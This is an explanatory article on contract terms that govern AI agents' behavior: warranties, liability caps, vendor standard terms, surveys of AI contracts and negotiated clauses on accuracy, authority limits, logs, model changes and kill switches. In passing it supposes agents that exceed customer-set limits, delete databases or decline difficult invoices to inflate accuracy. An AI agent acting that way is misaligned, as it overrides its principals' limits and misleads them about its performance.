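# Contractual Warranties about AI Behavior

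## What is a contractual promise about AI behavior?

A contractual promise about AI behavior is a contract term that says what an AI system will or will not do. The contract is between the company that sells the system (the vendor) and an organization that buys and uses it (the customer). For example, a vendor might promise that a system never spends money without a person's approval. If the promise proves false, the customer has a legal claim. Related terms cover where the customer's data goes, how the vendor keeps one customer's system separate from another's, and who pays when something goes wrong.

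Older software contracts had few terms of this kind because the software did little on its own. PYMNTS's *Contracting for Agentic AI Is Starting to Look Like Outsourcing*, a payments trade press article, describes how online subscriptions worked for about two decades. The vendor promised uptime, security standards and a discount after outages, and it capped its liability. A person looked at the screen and decided what to do. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, can approve a refund or trigger a payment before anyone looks. Yet *Moving from generative AI to AI agents*, from the law firm Faegre Drinker, observes that most agent products still come with a subscription agreement that typically promises only availability.

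People disagree about the purpose of behavioral terms. Some see them as private rules that can change how vendors build and run their systems, while others see them as a way to settle who bears a loss without changing the systems.

### One purchase, from questionnaire to renewal

Suppose a furniture maker wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent will read each invoice, match it to a purchase order, check that the supplier is on an approved list and release the money.

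Before anyone discusses price, the furniture maker's security team sends the vendor a security questionnaire, which is a standard list of questions. It asks whether the vendor encrypts stored invoices, which of its staff can read them, and what other companies handle the data. The answers help the customer decide whether to buy, but they may not bind the vendor afterwards, so a careful customer attaches them to the contract.

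Common Paper's *Cloud Service Agreement*, a free template, shows one way to arrange the commercial documents. An order form describes the product, the fee, the length of the subscription and the service level, meaning how reliably the service must run. A page of key terms contains the legal points that the two sides negotiate, such as the liability cap and any additional warranties. The rest is a long set of standard terms that most signers don't change. The order form prevails over the key terms, and the key terms prevail over the standard terms, so a promise about the agent is safer in the order form or the key terms. The template also allows for a trial period, and its example of a change for trials removes the vendor's warranties and indemnities, even though an agent on trial may be paying real suppliers.

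Data terms come in separate attachments. A data processing agreement governs personal data, and an AI addendum governs whether the vendor may train its models on the customer's material. Common Paper's standard terms let the vendor train on customer content after aggregating it and making reasonable efforts to remove identities. But if the parties attach the AI addendum, the vendor may train only on the categories they have ticked.

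The security schedule sets out how the vendor protects the service and, for an agent, what the agent can access. *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Stoel Rives, recommends that each agent have its own identity, short-lived credentials, and no more authority than its current task needs. For the furniture maker, this means the agent can pay suppliers on the approved list but cannot edit the list.

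The subscription renews automatically unless one side gives notice by a fixed date. By then the vendor may have replaced the underlying model, perhaps more than once. The customer's best chance to renegotiate the terms is before that date, while the customer can still choose not to renew.

Suppose that some months later, a fraudster sends an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but has new bank details, and the agent pays it. The furniture maker's lawyer then reviews the file.

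### The terms that decide who pays

The sample lines below are invented for the invoice agent.

| Term | What it does | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Express warranty | Promises in words that something is or will be so | "Vendor warrants that the Agent will pay only suppliers on the Approved List." |
| Implied warranty | Arises by law unless the contract removes it | None needed. A cautious customer might add: "Nothing here excludes the implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose." |
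| Representation | States a fact that leads the other side to sign | "Vendor represents that it has tested the Agent on invoices with altered bank details." |
| Indemnity | Covers the other side's loss from a specified event, usually a third party's claim | "Vendor will indemnify Customer against any supplier's claim arising from a payment the Agent misdirected." |
| Disclaimer | States that the vendor does not make a promise | "Vendor provides the Agent 'as is' and does not warrant that its decisions will be correct." |
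| Liability cap | Sets the most that one side can owe | "Neither party's total liability will exceed the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim." |
| Consequential loss | Names indirect loss, such as lost profit, usually in order to exclude it | "Neither party is liable for lost profits or other consequential loss." |
| Service credit | Discounts future fees after a missed service level | "If availability falls below the Service Level, Vendor will credit the agreed share of that month's fee." |

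Much of this vocabulary comes from the law on selling goods, though courts must decide how far that law applies to online AI services. Under the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), a seller can create an express warranty without using the word "warrant". A factual claim, a description or a sample is enough if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain, but praise or opinion is not. A product description with the words "pays only approved suppliers" could therefore create a warranty, but one with the words "the best accounts clerk you will ever hire" could not.

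An implied warranty can arise without being stated. Under the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014), a warranty of fitness arises when the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill. The phrase "as is" normally removes it, according to the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014). Express warranties are harder to disclaim. According to the official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, they rest on the "dickered" parts of a deal, meaning those the two sides haggled over, so a disclaimer in a printed form is inconsistent with them. A customer that wants a promise about AI behavior to survive a disclaimer therefore has good reason to negotiate it and put it in writing.

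Other clauses in a contract may leave even a solid warranty worth little. *The Limited Warranty Package* (1996), a law review article, describes how sellers combine a warranty with a narrow remedy, typically repair or replacement, and an exclusion of consequential loss. New York's definition of that loss, in the New York State Senate's *Buyer's Incidental and Consequential Damages*, includes losses that result from the buyer's own needs, if the seller had reason to know of those needs and the buyer could not reasonably have prevented the loss. That probably covers the furniture maker's losses if its workshop sits idle because an unpaid timber supplier stops delivering. Lawyers could dispute whether it also covers the misdirected payment itself. *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, points out that faulty agents tend to cause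 exactly the losses that contracts exclude, including lost revenue, regulatory fines and deleted databases.

### Four strengths of promise

The vendor could have promised the furniture maker that the agent will not pay an unapproved supplier. It could instead have promised to make reasonable efforts to prevent such payments, to test each release for them, or only to tell the customer when the model changes. A sales team might present any of these promises as an assurance about fraud, but they differ in what counts as a breach.

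A party that promises a result breaks its promise if the result does not occur. The clearest statement of this rule is in the Principles of International Commercial Contracts from UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute for private law. Parties can adopt the Principles for their contract, and tribunals sometimes use them to fill gaps. The official comments, set out in Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*, give the example of a distributor who promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000. The distributor is in breach, however hard it worked, unless an event beyond its control excuses it. By the same rule, a single payment to a supplier off the list breaches a promise that only listed suppliers will be paid.

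Under an effort promise, a party must do what a reasonable party of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. If the vendor took the usual precautions and the fraudster got through anyway, the vendor has not breached the promise. The comments add that a highly specialized firm, chosen for its expertise, must do more than an unsophisticated one. Few people can yet say what the usual precautions are for a new product, so a dispute is likely to depend on competing expert opinions.

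Contracts often leave it unclear which of these two promises the vendor made. Under the Principles, the answer then depends on the wording, the price and other terms, the normal degree of risk, and the customer's own influence over the outcome. A space agency that agrees to launch a satellite does not guarantee that it will reach orbit if 22 percent of past launches have failed. A seller who agrees to deliver 20 tons of steel on a set day guarantees delivery, because delivering steel is simple. A firm that trains another company's engineers in a new chemical process cannot promise that they will master it, since that depends partly on the engineers.

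The invoice agent could fall on either side, depending on how the vendor built it. If ordinary software blocks any payment to an account that isn't on the approved list, the promise resembles the steel example. If the vendor relies on a language model to detect suspicious payments, it is closer to the satellite example. The customer's influence matters too, because a furniture maker that lets its list go out of date has helped cause the failure. Some contracts combine the two strengths of promise. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, suggests borrowing from outsourcing contracts. The vendor would warrant that the agent's work meets professional standards as if people had done it, and also that the service conforms in material respects to the limits on its authority. The first warranty is a promise of care, while the second is close to a promise of a result, though the word "material" allows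 small departures.

A process promise covers the procedures the vendor follows. The vendor breaks it by releasing a version without the agreed tests, even if the agent never sends a payment to the wrong party. If the vendor runs the tests and the agent still pays a fraudster, the vendor has kept the promise. Process promises are useful because the customer can check them against records. But the customer may recover nothing for a skipped test that the agent would have passed.

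A party breaches an information promise by giving no notice, or by giving notice that is late or wrong, regardless of how the agent behaves. The value of the notice depends on what the furniture maker can do with it, such as rerunning its own checks or putting a clerk back in charge of large payments.

If a contract does not fix the quality of performance, the UNIDROIT default requires it to be reasonable and no worse than average. The reasonableness requirement is meant to stop a supplier from justifying poor performance by pointing to a poor market average. For a new kind of product, this requirement may matter more than the average.

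### Can a contract govern people outside it?

A contract binds the parties who sign it, but its terms can reach other companies. If every large customer asks for the approved-list check, the vendor will probably build it once and ship it to everyone, including customers who never asked. Standard forms spread terms with even less effort. Common Paper's template has a pre-ticked box for an indemnity against intellectual property claims and a blank line for additional warranties, so two companies in a hurry will tend to accept the indemnity and skip the additional warranties. Terms can also reach suppliers. The invoice-agent vendor may well rent its language model from a company that has no contract with the furniture maker. A flow-down clause obliges the vendor to impose the furniture maker's terms on that company.

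Michael Vandenbergh, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has studied such effects in environmental contracts. In *The New Wal-Mart Effect* (2007), he looked at 74 large firms in eight sectors and found that 53 percent, accounting for more than 78 percent of the group's sales, imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers. He calls this private governance, meaning rules of conduct that private parties set and enforce among themselves. He defends the label by pointing to the contracts' function. They restrain firms from doing harm, which is ordinarily a regulator's job, and they may fill in until regulation arrives or even displace it. The label is open to challenge, since no government signs these contracts and voters cannot remove the purchasing managers. The requirements also spread by imitation. Home Depot adopted its requirements after hundreds of protests, and its rival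 Lowe's allegedly did so after two phone calls. By the time of *Environmental Governance by Contract* (Vandenbergh and Moore, 2022), roughly 80 percent of the ten largest firms in seven sectors had such requirements.

Wide adoption does not show that the terms work. Vandenbergh sorts them into three kinds. Some set a standard of environmental performance, some require only that the supplier obey local law, and some require a management system, which is a process promise. Performance terms can be too vague to affect what suppliers do, and he doubts that anyone knows what Hewlett-Packard's suppliers do differently because of a duty of "safe" handling. Process terms can be more effective than they appear. He cites research by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell on oil tankers, whose owners largely ignored treaty limits on discharges at sea but complied far more often with a rule requiring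 pollution-control equipment. Insurers and ship inspectors could add the equipment to checks they already made.

Flow-down, in which suppliers pass requirements on to their own suppliers, was the weak point. Vandenbergh found little sign that requirements reached past the first tier of suppliers. Ford applied its rule to direct suppliers but only encouraged it for the next tier. For the invoice agent, the company that trained the model would be in that next tier.

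The rival view is that a contract only divides risk. Practicing lawyers often talk this way. Taft's *The Expanding Prevalence of AI Clauses in Contracts*, for instance, presents AI warranties as a way to allocate uncertainty. On this view, the approved-list warranty is part of the price. The vendor estimates what misdirected payments will cost it, then raises the fee or lowers its liability cap. It pays claims instead of improving the agent if that is cheaper.

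Vandenbergh concedes that some clauses, especially indemnities, shift the cost of liability, and his figures suggest where each view fits. Among company acquisitions with environmental terms, 96 percent had representations and warranties, but only 3 percent let a party monitor the other after closing and 1 percent set a performance standard, which looks like dividing risk. Among loans with such terms, 60 percent provided for monitoring and 88 percent required the borrower to obey environmental law. A lender has reason to care how the borrower behaves because it stays exposed until the borrower repays. A customer with an AI agent running in its accounts department is more like the lender.

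The evidence that supply contracts change conduct is mixed. Cen, Dai and colleagues find that environmental covenants cause suppliers to cut toxic emissions significantly and hire more environmental specialists. Vandenbergh, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Boundary of the Firm*, report that the estimated savings from supply-chain contracting fell from 563 million tons of carbon dioxide a year in 2019 to 43 million in 2024, amid resistance to corporate environmental programs. Some critics dismiss the practice as costless signaling. Vandenbergh and colleagues think reputation explains much of the practice. In three surveys with 2,400 respondents, people blamed corporate buyers for their suppliers' pollution, and blamed them more when the buyer had more control, but the blame had limited effect on what they intended to buy.

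The furniture maker doesn't need such pressure to ask for the approved-list warranty, because its own money is at risk. It has less reason to negotiate on behalf of the timber supplier, who also loses money when a payment goes astray and never sees the contract.

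## What do AI companies promise in their standard terms?

If the invoice agent's vendor rents its language model from a larger company, it accepts that company's published terms by clicking a button, unless it spends enough to negotiate. Those terms affect what the vendor can afford to promise the furniture maker, because the vendor must cover any loss it can't pass back to the model company.

### Three contracts side by side

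As of November 2026, businesses use Anthropic's models under its *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI's general contract is the OpenAI Services Agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) adds rules for particular products and prevails if the two conflict. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives published terms, dates the current Services Agreement to January 1, 2026. The passages ConductAtlas quotes on indirect loss and exit rights match OpenAI's May 2025 text, which also contained a performance warranty. The edition for federal agencies, which OpenAI cleared with the US General Services Administration in April 2026, contains the same warranty, so the current commercial version very probably does too. Microsoft's warranty and cap are in the Microsoft Customer Agreement, and its rules for AI products are in *For Online Services*.

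| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance warranty | None. Each side warrants only that it has authority to sign | The service conforms in material respects to its documentation | The online service meets its service level agreement |
| Disclaimer | "As is"; no promise that output is accurate or complete | "As is" apart from the warranty; no promise that output is accurate | All other warranties, express or implied |
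| Liability cap | Fees paid in the past twelve months | Fees paid in the twelve months before the event | Subscription fees for the product in the twelve months before the incident |
| Outside the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, willful misconduct, fees the customer owes | Defense of third-party claims, intellectual property violations, gross negligence, willful misconduct, and breaches of confidentiality other than those involving customer data |
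| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims over the service, its training data or its output | Intellectual property claims over the service or its output | Intellectual property claims over the product and, on conditions, its output |
| Right to change | May change the terms on 30 days' notice | May update the service; the customer may leave if an update materially reduces functionality | May make commercially reasonable changes to the service; existing terms stay fixed during a subscription |

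Google Cloud's terms are broadly similar. ConductAtlas records a liability cap of twelve months' fees and a disclaimer of every implied warranty. Google's extra indemnity for AI output covers a list of named services. The list includes Google Cloud's main model interface only when the customer uses generally available versions of models such as Gemini, so experimental versions are not covered.

OpenAI's warranty is the only one in the table that covers what the service does. Its value depends on the documentation, which OpenAI writes. The customer has a claim if the documentation describes a control that blocks payments above a set amount and that control fails. But if the documentation warns that the model can misread documents, misreading an invoice does not breach the warranty.

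Microsoft warrants less for its online services, promising only that they will meet their service level agreements. These agreements typically measure availability, so an agent that stayed online but paid the wrong people all month would probably still meet its service level. The same Microsoft agreement contains broader warranties for other products and services. Software that the customer installs must perform substantially as documented for a year, and Microsoft's consultants must work with the care and skill of their profession. An AI agent may do a consultant's job, but it is usually sold as an online service, and neither of these warranties covers online services. Microsoft may not have written these terms with AI agents in mind, since it used almost the same wording in a subscription agreement of March 2019, years before companies sold agents built on large language models.

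Anthropic promises nothing about its models' performance, but it makes firm promises about its own conduct. For instance, it agrees not to train models on a business customer's inputs or outputs. A company can more easily guarantee what it will do with data than what a model will write.

Suppose the invoice agent's vendor paid Anthropic $50,000 over the past year, and the agent sends $400,000 to a fraudster. The cap would limit the vendor's claim to $50,000, but the claim would probably fail anyway, because Anthropic gave no warranty that the payment could breach. If OpenAI supplied the model, the vendor would have to show that the model's behavior contradicted a statement in the documentation. If Microsoft supplied it, the vendor would have to show that Microsoft missed a service level, and its only remedy would be whatever the service level agreement provides.

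OpenAI's agreement lets customers claim more kinds of loss for a security failure than for a failure of model behavior. Normally, neither side is liable for indirect losses such as lost profit. If OpenAI breaches its security commitments, the customer can claim those losses, although the twelve-month cap still limits the total. The agreement makes no such exception when a model departs from its documentation.

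### Who answers for an agent's actions

Section 14 of OpenAI's service terms, in the version of November 13, 2026, covers what OpenAI calls "dots" and related agentic features. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give them and is responsible for the actions they take on its behalf. It must set limits and supervise the agent as closely as the task and its possible consequences require. For purchases, the customer must monitor its accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. If the furniture maker had used OpenAI's own agent to pay invoices, these terms would have required it to report the forged one to its bank.

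This arrangement is defensible because the customer knows its suppliers and decides which accounts the agent can reach, while OpenAI can't easily tell whether $9,000 for oak is a normal order. It is harder to defend when a customer sets a limit and the agent ignores it, but section 14 has no exception for this. A lawyer could argue that an agent that breaks its instructions isn't acting "on your behalf", as the section requires, but that is a weak argument to rely on for a large loss.

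Microsoft's customers are responsible for the design and use of any agent they build with its AI services, even if they start from Microsoft's own templates. The Customer Agreement also requires a customer to defend Microsoft if a third party claims to have been harmed by the customer's use of a product. So if the timber supplier sued Microsoft over a missing payment, Microsoft's customer would have to pay for the defense and any judgment, and the liability cap would not apply.

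Microsoft's terms go further for what it calls high-risk use, which is any use in which a failure of the service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. If the furniture maker lets an agent control its timber-drying kiln and a fire spreads to the workshop next door, it must indemnify Microsoft against the neighbor's claim without limit, even if the neighbor alleges that Microsoft designed the service negligently. A court might not enforce that obligation in full.

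According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud extended its list of prohibited uses in October 2026 to cover AI agents as well as its services. It also extended the indemnity that customers owe Google to cover breaches involving agents.

Marketing and contract terms differ most in products for particular professions. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, but under its terms clinicians must not rely primarily or solely on the output when making decisions about a patient. Under a general clause, OpenAI's services are also not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Financial Services for information only. A hospital pays for such a product partly to save doctors' time, and checking the output uses up some of the time saved, though the hospital's lawyers may find the terms reasonable because doctors should check the output anyway.

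### What happens when the product changes

A customer might test an agent thoroughly in March and find it running on a different model in June. The standard terms give customers some notice of changes, but mostly of changes other than replacing the model.

Anthropic may revise its terms with 30 days' posted notice, but not retroactively. Customers can leave at any time, which gives them some protection if they can move to another model quickly. Anthropic can also suspend a customer's access for several reasons, including if serving the customer would materially raise its costs, and it owes nothing for losses caused by the suspension.

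OpenAI must notify customers when an update materially reduces the functionality of a service. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, which is very little time to test a business process on a rival's model. A customer who leaves must give thirty days' notice and may owe any unpaid minimum commitment. Under the May 2025 text, that commitment falls due when the contract ends unless the customer terminates "for cause", and it's unclear whether leaving over reduced functionality counts. If a new model can do everything the old one could but approves borderline invoices more readily, the service arguably hasn't lost any functionality, so OpenAI would have no duty under this clause to notify customers.

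Microsoft fixes the terms of an online service for the length of a subscription, except for new features. A customer that renews each year may therefore find much new wording at renewal. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four revisions that year to the section on responsible use of AI services, in May, July, August and November. Microsoft described two of them as minor updates for clarity. The log may be incomplete. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reports in *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) that in June Microsoft dropped a copyright designation for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, without announcing it.

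New features also tend to come with the fewest promises, so a company that wants the newest agent may have to use it without any. OpenAI supplies beta services "as is", accepts no liability for them and excludes them from its indemnities. It also warns that they have not gone through the same security measures and audits as its other services. Google's earlier terms, quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, similarly offered no service level commitment and no indemnity for products before general release.

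### Why vendors cover copyright claims but not behavior

If a photographer sues a business because an AI system's output copied a picture, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google will each defend the business, subject to exclusions. OpenAI also promises not to materially reduce its output indemnity without the customer's written agreement. The three companies in the table offer no comparable protection when an agent deletes a database.

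Part of the explanation is that software companies have long defended customers against claims that a product infringes someone's rights. Microsoft presented its promise about AI output as an extension of that defense. When it extended the promise to the Azure OpenAI Service, it said it wanted to address customers' worries about infringement. Vendors had a reason to extend the defense because worried customers were hesitating.

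According to Mack in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, vendors also argue that AI is probabilistic, which makes rigid behavioral warranties hard to enforce. This is true of many tasks, but it can't be the only reason vendors refuse such warranties. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted paragraph is also partly a matter of chance, and vendors cover that risk without a cap.

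Control is probably a better explanation. The model company chose the training data and built the filters, and its customers cannot inspect either very well. The exclusions from the copyright indemnities fit this account, because they mostly remove risks that the customer creates. Anthropic does not cover claims that arise from the customer's own inputs, from its changes to the output, or from its use of the output as a trademark. By contrast, the harm from an agent's mistakes depends on what the customer has connected it to, so the model company does not know how large a loss it would be insuring. A misread digit in a draft report wastes a few minutes, but in a payment instruction it could cost the furniture maker a year's profit.

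Vendors would also face more claims over an agent's errors than over copyright. A copyright claim requires a rights holder who notices the copying and thinks a lawsuit is worthwhile. The vendor then runs the defense, which it would want to do anyway because a ruling against its customer could hurt it in later cases. An agent's errors are more frequent, and the customer who suffers them usually notices. A vendor that paid for every error would have to charge much more or build a much better agent.

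This explains why vendors won't insure every loss an agent causes, but not why they refuse narrow promises about things they control, such as a spending limit that ordinary software enforces. The more likely reason for refusing those is that customers who click "I agree" have no way to ask for them.

### Copyright cover that depends on safety features

Customers can lose the copyright indemnity through their own choices. OpenAI withdraws it if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature that OpenAI provides. The first of Microsoft's five conditions is that the customer must not have disabled, evaded or interfered with the product's safety systems while producing the output in question.

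Some Microsoft products let customers configure those systems themselves. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out what these customers must do. Suppose the furniture maker uses the Azure OpenAI Service to build a tool that writes its catalog. The furniture maker must include a metaprompt (a standing instruction to the model) directing the model to avoid copyright infringement. It must also test the tool for output that copies other people's work, fix any significant copying it finds, and keep a report of the results. Because the tool writes text, the furniture maker must also run two filters in blocking mode, one that detects protected text and one that detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

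A customer that generates code may let the filter for protected code simply label a match, provided the customer complies with the license that the label cites. Customers who want speed can choose a filter that checks text after the model has sent it out, but the copyright commitment does not cover any text that this filter flags.

Microsoft gives customers six months to adopt most new requirements. A customer that brings a claim must prove that it met all of them.

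These conditions are process promises that the customer makes to the vendor. They seem well designed to change conduct. An engineer can check whether a filter is on, much as a ship inspector could check whether an oil tanker had its pollution-control equipment, and the customer loses a valuable indemnity if the filter is off. The jailbreak filter is also useful well beyond copyright, because a customer that keeps it on to protect its indemnity makes its tool harder to misuse for fraud or harassment.

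The incentive to keep filters on is limited, because Microsoft asks for proof only when a customer brings a claim. A company that never expects a copyright suit therefore loses little by turning them off. OpenAI's condition is harder to follow, because the customer has to work out which features are "relevant" and could lose its cover for not using a feature it never knew about. Anthropic's indemnity has no exclusion for disabled filters, but it covers only use that complies with Anthropic's terms, including its usage policy. Google Cloud says it offers its output indemnity on the assumption that the customer follows responsible AI practices. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces Google wording under which cover also ends for output that the customer uses after a rights holder notifies the customer of a claim.

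A vendor could write a behavioral warranty in the same way, promising that an agent will stay within its payment limit as long as the customer keeps the approval step switched on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft make no such promise in their standard terms.

### What surveys of AI contracts found

Studies of larger groups of contracts suggest that these companies' terms are fairly typical, though more generous than most on copyright. In March 2025, Mack compared a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for ordinary online software, using data from TermScout, which rates and certifies technology contracts and holds thousands of them.

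| Term | AI contracts | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor warrants that the service matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Contract caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor claims rights to data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Articles that repeat the 17 percent figure differ on what it measures, probably because Mack reports it for two terms, a warranty about performance and a promise to obey the law. Only the warranty covers whether the product works as described.

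Most software vendors cap their liability, and AI vendors do so only slightly more often. The gap is much larger for the warranty that a product will work as documented, which AI vendors offer less often by 25 percentage points. A customer that moves from ordinary software to AI is therefore about as likely to face a cap, but often loses a warranty it could have based a claim on. Only 33 percent of the AI contracts included an indemnity for intellectual property claims, so the large companies' copyright cover was far from standard.

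Mack does not say how many AI contracts were in the sample or how TermScout chose them, so it is hard to know how well the percentages represent the whole market. The data figure suggests that the sample included many companies with looser terms than the largest vendors, though data rights can cover much more than training. The figures also predate much of the spread of agents, and some vendors will have rewritten their contracts since.

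*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) is a closer study of fewer documents. It covers 14 documents for nine AI coding tools, all accessed on February 12, 2026. Two researchers coded the clauses independently and discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed. They repeatedly found that the provider gives the user whatever rights it has in the output, and in exchange the user takes responsibility for whether the output is correct and lawful.

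The tools differ more in who pays if somebody sues. Replit, a coding platform, requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use. Cursor, a code editor, requires users to defend its maker against claims over unauthorized use, legal violations or content they submit. OpenAI indemnifies business customers under certain conditions.

Treude's sample mixes consumer and business terms, so some of its details don't apply to business customers. For example, Treude quotes a liability cap for Anthropic of the greater of $100 or the amount paid, but that cap comes from the consumer terms. The sample's only Amazon document is a 2023 service level agreement for its CodeWhisperer tool, which is poor evidence of what Amazon promises today.

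Treude argues that the documents treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent decided for itself. That made sense when a programmer accepted or rejected each suggested line of code, but it makes less sense when an agent plans and carries out a long series of changes while the programmer is away. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's section on agents explicitly takes the approach Treude describes.

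Large customers negotiate their contracts, so published terms might give too gloomy a picture. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) examined more than 670 publicly filed agreements for technology services or development, all signed since the start of 2023, and found that terms specific to AI rarely appeared. Companies generally file a contract publicly because it is important to their business, so both sides in these deals could afford lawyers. Some of the agreements may have had little to do with AI, and the absence of AI terms in those is not significant. But suppliers of technology services now use AI in much of their work, and a customer whose contract never mentions it has to rely on general clauses about quality and care.

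## What do business customers negotiate about behavior?

A customer with enough money at stake can refuse the published terms and negotiate. Lawyers have written plenty of advice on what to ask for, but most negotiated contracts are confidential, so the compromises below are mainly ones that lawyers recommend or say they have seen. The most detailed set of requests is in *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026), a model contract whose nine authors include in-house lawyers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Caterpillar and Capital One.

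### Accuracy levels

An accuracy clause sets the share of tasks the system must get right. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) gives the example of correctly processing 99 percent of invoices against the purchase order. Bridge and colleagues also limit the hallucination rate (the share of outputs with false, invented or unsupported claims) and the refusal rate (the share of proper requests the system declines). Without a limit on refusals, a vendor could raise the agent's accuracy by having it decline every difficult invoice.

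To keep such a promise, the vendor's engineers need a set of invoices with known correct answers, and they must test every new version on it. They must also keep checking live results by a method both sides accept.

Vendors object to accuracy warranties on the grounds that AI is probabilistic, that the parties may dispute the measurements, and that accuracy depends on what the customer feeds in. Bridge and colleagues advise customers to concede that accuracy is statistical and to limit the promise to named tasks that both sides can measure. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, suggests a compromise in which the customer can ask for a fix if performance falls well below the agreed benchmark, for example by more than 10 percent. If the vendor does not fix the problem within 30 days, the customer can drop that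 part of the service and get a refund.

That tolerance is much looser than it sounds. Ten percent below 99 percent is about 89 percent, so before the customer had any remedy, the agent could mishandle almost eleven invoices in a hundred instead of one. A customer would do better to state the tolerance as a number of errors.

Service credits don't help much when an AI behaves poorly. In Bridge and colleagues' contract, they apply only to downtime, at 10 to 50 percent of the monthly fee. If the vendor misses an accuracy target for two periods in a row, the customer may end the contract, get a refund of prepaid fees, and keep its other legal claims. Lawyers at a roundtable described in Loeb & Loeb's *Key takeaways from the contracting roundtable at Loeb's AI Summit* also found credits often insufficient and suggested requiring vendors to retrain the model and correct its output.

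### Limits and approvals

Lawyers use the term "delegation of authority," borrowed from outsourcing, for a list of what an AI agent may do, what it may not do, and when it must stop and ask a person. In one of Mayer Brown's examples, an agent may offer a customer a repair visit but not a refund.

Ordinary software can enforce many of these limits, but engineers also need to build a queue that holds a payment until someone approves it. Vendors seem more willing to promise that an agent will stay within its limits than that it will be accurate. Mayer Brown observes that a vendor may be more willing to give this warranty the more precisely the contract defines the limits.

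Standard terms can give customers far less protection. Natterbox's *AI Product Addendum*, from a vendor of business phone software, makes the client solely responsible for reviewing, testing and approving any action the AI takes. Mayer Brown proposes a compromise in which the vendor indemnifies the customer against third-party claims when the agent exceeds its authority, except where the harm was caused by the customer's own setup, its faulty data, or an action its employee approved.

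The exception for approved actions can expose customers to unexpected losses. A clerk who approves 300 payments a day will eventually approve a bad one, and the customer then bears the loss. Setting a low approval threshold may therefore reduce the vendor's liability more than it reduces fraud. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) nonetheless suggests that a customer whose vendor refuses to indemnify it for inaccurate output should use the refusal to bargain for human review. The customer would then be giving up a claim for money in exchange for a change in how the system works, which is worthwhile only if the reviewers have enough time to do the job.

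### Action logs

A log clause requires the vendor to record what the agent did and to let the customer see the record. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) lists the records the customer should be able to get, including the agent's instructions, the tools it used and the model version. Engineers have to build in logging from the start because they can't reliably reconstruct an agent's steps afterwards. Records of inputs and actions will probably settle more disputes than the model's own explanation of its reasons, which may be wrong.

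Vendors worry more about audits than about keeping logs. According to ThoughtRiver, they often see an audit as a way for others to get at their trade secrets. The usual compromise is one audit a year by an outside auditor whom both sides accept and who must keep the results confidential. The auditor does not see the model's design or the sources of its training data unless there is evidence of a breach. Vendors may also offer a standard security report instead of an audit, but Bridge and colleagues warn that such reports may not cover risks specific to AI.

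### Model changes and drift

Bridge and colleagues' contract forbids changes that materially worsen performance. If a planned change is likely to do so, the vendor must give notice, and the customer may stay on the old version or leave without penalty. The customer may also keep a version unchanged ("pin" it) for at least twelve months after its release. The vendor must then give 90 days' notice before retiring it.

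Pinning requires engineers to run and maintain several versions at once, and vendors object to the cost. The authors treat 12 months as a starting point for negotiation, and suggest six for customers who want improvements quickly and 24 for those with long testing requirements. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, from another law firm, describes a cheaper protection called shadow mode, in which the AI runs alongside live work without affecting it until it has been shown to work well. The furniture maker could compare the payments a new version would have made with those the old version made.

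Accuracy can also fall when nobody has changed the model. Shumaker's *The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark* attributes this drift to changes in the customer's policies, products and clientele. The invoice agent, for example, might become less accurate after a timber supplier redesigns its invoices. A drift clause requires the vendor to respond to a measured decline, often by retraining the model within a fixed period. A vendor that rents its model may be unable to retrain it, and would then have to adjust the instructions, add checks or switch models.

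Vendors answer that the customer may have caused the decline. For integration deals, Mayer Brown advises excusing the vendor only if it promptly reports the customer's failure, limits the effects where it reasonably can, and completes an analysis showing that the failure caused the missed target.

### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

Morgan Lewis describes "kill-switch" rights that let a customer suspend an agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees. Engineers need to build the switch so that it cuts off the agent's access to other systems and leaves half-finished payments in a known state. The contract should also state whether the customer pays while the agent is off, because a customer that must keep paying will hesitate to stop it. In larger projects the customer and vendor may share control, so Mayer Brown recommends naming who can suspend an agent, reduce its authority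 or restore an earlier version.

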